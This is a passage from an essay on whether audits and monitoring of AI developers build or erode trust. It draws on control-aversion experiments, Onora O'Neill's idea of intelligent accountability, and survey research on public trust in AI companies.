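Each average combines two opposite effects, because a minimum makes selfish agents give more but offends some generous ones. Suppose six agents in ten would freely give 40 points and the other four would give nothing, for an average of 24. With a minimum of 10, the selfish agents add 4 points to the average, but the principal still loses if the generous ones cut their giving to less than about 33. With a smaller minimum, the selfish agents add less, so a smaller cut by the generous ones cancels the gain. The results therefore count most heavily against weak controls, which may offend generous agents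 just as much as strong ones do.

Later experiments found that control did less harm. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran the versions with the two lower minimums four more times, with 476 people. Control again made some agents less generous, but usually not by enough to undo much of its benefit. Yet when they asked people how motivated they would feel in imaginary jobs, the answers resembled those that Kosfeld and Falk had collected. People's answers suggested more harm from control than their choices did when points were worth money. An executive who warns that audits will ruin her staff's morale may be overestimating the harm in the same way.

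Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then paid another 228 people the same fee whatever they chose in the game. This time, control clearly did more harm than good. One explanation is that people are more generous when it costs them nothing, so control can reduce their generosity by more. If so, audits are more likely to discourage the small favours that staff do without thinking, such as mentioning an odd result nobody asked about, than expensive safety work, which companies do for many reasons.

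The effect of control also depends on who imposes it and how. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports that control did less harm when principals exercised it through impersonal rules. De Chiara, in *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, found that people reacted worse to control by their direct superior than by someone further up. Both results favour legally required inspections of every large developer over extra checks by a manager who singles out one team.

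In these experiments, the principals limited what agents could do but didn't investigate what they had done, as an audit would. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* comes closer to an audit. Its researchers hired students to identify euro coins, checked some of their work and penalised mistakes. Checking improved the work only when the penalties were harsh. Nobody checked the students' punctuality, and it was noticeably worse under monitoring, whatever the penalties. About a tenth of the students stole, and monitoring didn't change that.

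### From students to companies

A company can't feel slighted by monitoring, at least not in the way a student in a laboratory can, and a board seems unlikely to cut its safety budget because it resents an audit. When Gujarat's factories came under stricter and more honest audits, the dirtiest ones polluted less. But those factories may have cared little about pollution to begin with, so the audits had little goodwill to drive out. Some AI developers do more for safety than any law requires, so they have more goodwill that monitoring could drive out.

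They could lose it even if nobody takes offence. Once a law sets a minimum, a finance director can ask why the company is spending more than that, and the question may be hard to answer if the company already meets the auditors' requirements. The coin experiment also suggests that if auditors examine only the two tests in the release promise, the company may do those tests better but give less thought to a third danger that nobody has promised to look for.

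Laboratory results probably apply more directly to a company's staff. A researcher who joined a developer because she cares about safety may well resent an inspector who treats her as a suspect, and may do only what the inspector asks. But she could equally welcome an outsider who sides with her against an impatient manager. Her reaction depends largely on whether she thinks the inspector is checking up on her or on the people who might ignore her.

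O'Neill worries more specifically about candour, saying that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". Head teachers and employers write bland references, and people writing official reports play down whatever is sensitive. In the case where a manager shortened "the August version passed" to "the model passed", the engineer's frank report was the only document that could have exposed the mistake. If she had expected to read it in a newspaper, she might have written only that testing was complete, and the auditors would have had no way to find the mistake.

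This is plausible, but O'Neill supports it with examples rather than measurements, and her examples mostly concern publication. An auditor who reads an engineer's notes in confidence and publishes only her own conclusions gives the engineer less reason to be guarded. So there is a case for developers publishing test results and records of what a model did, which wouldn't embarrass staff, while evaluators keep private the notes in which employees recorded their doubts. Confidentiality won't help an engineer who is afraid of her own employer, however, and she may be guarded even if there is no audit.

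### Trust that fits its object

O'Neill argues that more trust isn't always better, so it need not be a loss if audits make people a little less trusting. Small children trust blindly, but she thinks adults should aim to trust people who deserve it and refuse people who don't, which requires being able to ask questions. On her view, some checking is part of trusting well: "Well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." She recalls that Socrates refused to write his philosophy down because a text can travel to places where nobody can question its author.

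We can describe this more exactly with three terms from research on how people use automated systems. As Baltes and colleagues explain, Lee and See call trust well calibrated if it matches what the trustee can do. Trust has high resolution if it changes considerably when the trustee's abilities change, and high specificity if it distinguishes between tasks and circumstances. The terms also apply to trust in companies. If a developer dropped an important safety promise and a customer's confidence didn't change, her trust would have low resolution.

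Trust can be based on good evidence and still be misplaced. Baltes and colleagues give the example of someone who receives regular reports on a trustee's performance and doesn't know that they are forged. Her trust is justified, because she has good evidence, but it isn't well grounded, because the trustee is worse than she thinks. Trust can also be well grounded by luck without being justified, as when a user trusts a careful developer only because its chatbot is charming.

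If a company raises trust without becoming more trustworthy, people may rely on it when the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. Suppose someone gains 10 from using a developer's system if the developer tested it properly, and loses 90 if it didn't. She should use it only if the chance of proper testing is above 90 per cent, since at that point the expected gain and loss are both 9. In general, if the benefit is b and the loss is l, she should rely on the developer only when the chance that it is trustworthy exceeds l/(b + l).

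Now suppose the true chance is 80 per cent and she knows it. She doesn't use the system, so she neither gains nor loses. If advertising persuades her that the chance is 95 per cent, she uses it and can expect to lose 10 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10). If the company instead improves its testing until the true chance is 95 per cent, and she learns this, she trusts the system just as much as she would after the advertising, but she can expect to gain 5.

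By the same sum, raising trust alone would help if she had underestimated the developer. If the developer had been 95 per cent likely to test properly all along and she had put the figure at 80, she would have been missing out on the gain of 5. Companies that complain of unfair suspicion may sometimes be right. But they need to offer evidence that a careless company could not produce just as easily, or they will persuade people to rely on careless companies too.

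Misplaced trust can also harm people other than those who hold it. If customers will believe a company whatever it does, it has less reason to test its systems carefully. It may also face less pressure for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI development or banning the most advanced systems, while those who trusted government more were more likely to support these measures. The survey dates from 2023, when far fewer people had much experience with these companies. It also can't show that trust caused the opposition, because people who dislike regulation may already think better of business. But if trust explains even part of the difference, a company that persuades its customers to trust it too much also weakens protection for people who have never used its products.

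### When accountability produces paperwork

In her lectures, O'Neill mainly attacked the way Britain was trying to make its public services trustworthy. Governments had set targets for schools, hospitals, universities and the police, and demanded detailed records to show whether they had met them. She thought the indicators measured what was easy to measure. If one examination board set easier papers, schools had reason to use it even if its syllabus was worse. Hospitals could shorten their waiting lists faster by concentrating on some procedures, even if other patients were in greater need. Police officers had to prepare so much paperwork for each case that they brought fewer criminals to court.

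She also said that professionals were accountable to the public in theory, but in practice they answered to regulators, government departments and funders. Time they could have spent on patients or pupils went into protecting themselves against complaints. She saw no sign that this had restored public trust, since polls reported more mistrust in the years when the controls multiplied.

The argument from the polls is weak, since many things besides paperwork could have made people more suspicious in those years. O'Neill herself doubts that people trusted less than before and thinks the polls mostly record what people like to say. Her examples of perverse incentives are much stronger because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of schools or hospitals.

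AI developers could easily repeat the mistake. The tests a model has passed and the pages in a risk report are easy to count. If regulators judged companies by these numbers, safety staff might spend the weeks before a release filling in forms about dangers they already understood.

O'Neill instead proposes what she calls intelligent accountability. Institutions would keep some freedom to run themselves in ways that suit their work. They would explain what they had done, including their failures, to independent people with the time and experience to judge it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which examined the company's arguments as well as its conclusions, are fairly close to this.

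But intelligent accountability depends on intelligent and honest judges. A box on a form is crude, but anyone can see whether the company ticked it, while experts may disagree for reasons no outsider can assess. For AI developers, some plain requirements are therefore worth keeping alongside expert reviews. For example, whether a company tested the model it sold is a yes-or-no question that should not be left to professional judgement.

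O'Neill also thinks reformers have fought secrecy when they should have fought deception. Families and doctors keep many secrets without deceiving anyone. A developer can likewise be honest about whether its model helped with a biological weapon without publishing how. Publishing more can also bury the important facts among thousands that hardly anyone will read. The public needs less information than transparency enthusiasts suppose, as long as people can find out who vouches for a claim and someone independent can test it.

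### What makes people trust an AI company

Such advice assumes that people respond to evidence that a company is trustworthy. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, studied which characteristics of a company affect trust most. They showed people descriptions of imaginary AI companies, using three levels each of benevolence, transparency, reliability, data quality and adherence to outside standards.

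Transparency and benevolence had the greatest effect. People preferred companies that explained their technology clearly, asked the public for its views and acted on them. Following national or international standards also helped. Technical performance and data quality mattered less, because people assumed the technology would work well enough for their limited use of it.

Prissé and colleagues conclude that these practices will foster public confidence, and they probably will. From O'Neill's point of view, though, the results are a warning. Clear explanations and public consultations are good, but a company can provide both without testing its models any better. People cared least about whether the product worked, which they took for granted, but they have no grounds for doing so when it comes to dangerous abilities. A developer trying to maximise trust would conclude from this study that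 it should spend any extra money on communication. The effect of outside standards is more encouraging, provided the standards are demanding and someone checks that the company meets them.

The historian Ute Frevert's work helps to explain why companies want people's trust as well as their business. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) summarises her history of the word "trust" in Germany. People used it mostly about God in the eighteenth century, about family and friends in the nineteenth, and increasingly about organisations, politicians and services in the twentieth. The word kept its warm associations as its use spread. Frevert concludes that anyone who appeals to trust makes something impersonal seem personal, and profits from it.

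Amodei has rejected advertising as a way to win trust. In remarks that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on August 16, he agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that he and other leaders had caused it by warning about the dangers. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, and said ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always looking for new ways to exploit them. Some people had urged Anthropic to run a glossy, optimistic campaign. He thought promising to cure cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and said "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

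This is a better answer than advertising because it would require the company to do something. Curing cancer would show that Anthropic was extremely capable and had put some of its ability to good use, but it would show much less about whether the company tells the truth about its safety tests. Drug companies have saved millions of lives, yet plenty of people who gladly take their medicines don't trust what they publish about side effects. In the remarks that Willison quotes, Amodei says the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't delivered the benefits they promised. Delivering those benefits wouldn't answer people who fear that the companies are hiding risks.

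It is also hard to tell how deep the crisis goes. O'Neill observes that people who tell pollsters they don't trust the water companies mostly still drink tap water, though they could boil it or buy bottled water. Similarly, Baltes and colleagues note that many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. A programmer can check the code, so her behaviour may show only that she finds a flawed tool useful. O'Neill also concedes that where people can't opt out, what they do is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Nobody can opt out of the risk that a stranger will misuse a powerful model, so there is little evidence, beyond what people say, of whether they trust developers on what the release promise covers.

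### The case for healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues go further than O'Neill and argue that distrust itself can be worth encouraging. They write about AI systems, but their main example depends on the company behind the system. A health insurer uses AI to predict its customers' future illnesses, and charges them more or refuses to cover them based on the predictions. Although independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement, a customer may still be right to distrust it, because the insurer makes money when the system overestimates her risk. This reason holds even if the system has never overestimated anyone's risk. She may also be unable to see how it reaches its scores, or think that no machine should make such a decision.

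An AI developer has a similar incentive to underestimate the danger of a model it wants to sell. A clean audit should make people less suspicious of the result, but the company will still have that incentive when it tests its next model, so it is sensible and fair to keep the incentive in mind even after a good report.

Paaßen and colleagues also stress that trust and distrust can exist together. Someone can trust a system to do what its makers trained it for and distrust it for anything else. A government could likewise trust a developer to report its model's test score accurately, but distrust the developer's opinion on whether the score is good enough and give that decision to somebody else.

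But distrust can become as careless as blind trust. O'Neill describes a "culture of suspicion" in which conscientious professionals resemble Cassandra, the prophetess who told the truth and wasn't believed, though people still demand their services. If the public thought equally badly of every AI developer, a company that delayed a model at great expense would get no more credit than one that lied about its tests, and would have less reason to delay the next model. Healthy distrust has to respond to evidence, so people who distrust developers should be able to say what would make them distrust them less.

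A developer can make that easier for them. Before it tests a model, it can announce what result would stop the release and who outside the company will confirm it. Afterwards, it can let the evaluators publish what they couldn't establish as well as what they found. Some readers would trust the company less after reading such a report, and if the report was accurate, the company should accept that as a good outcome.
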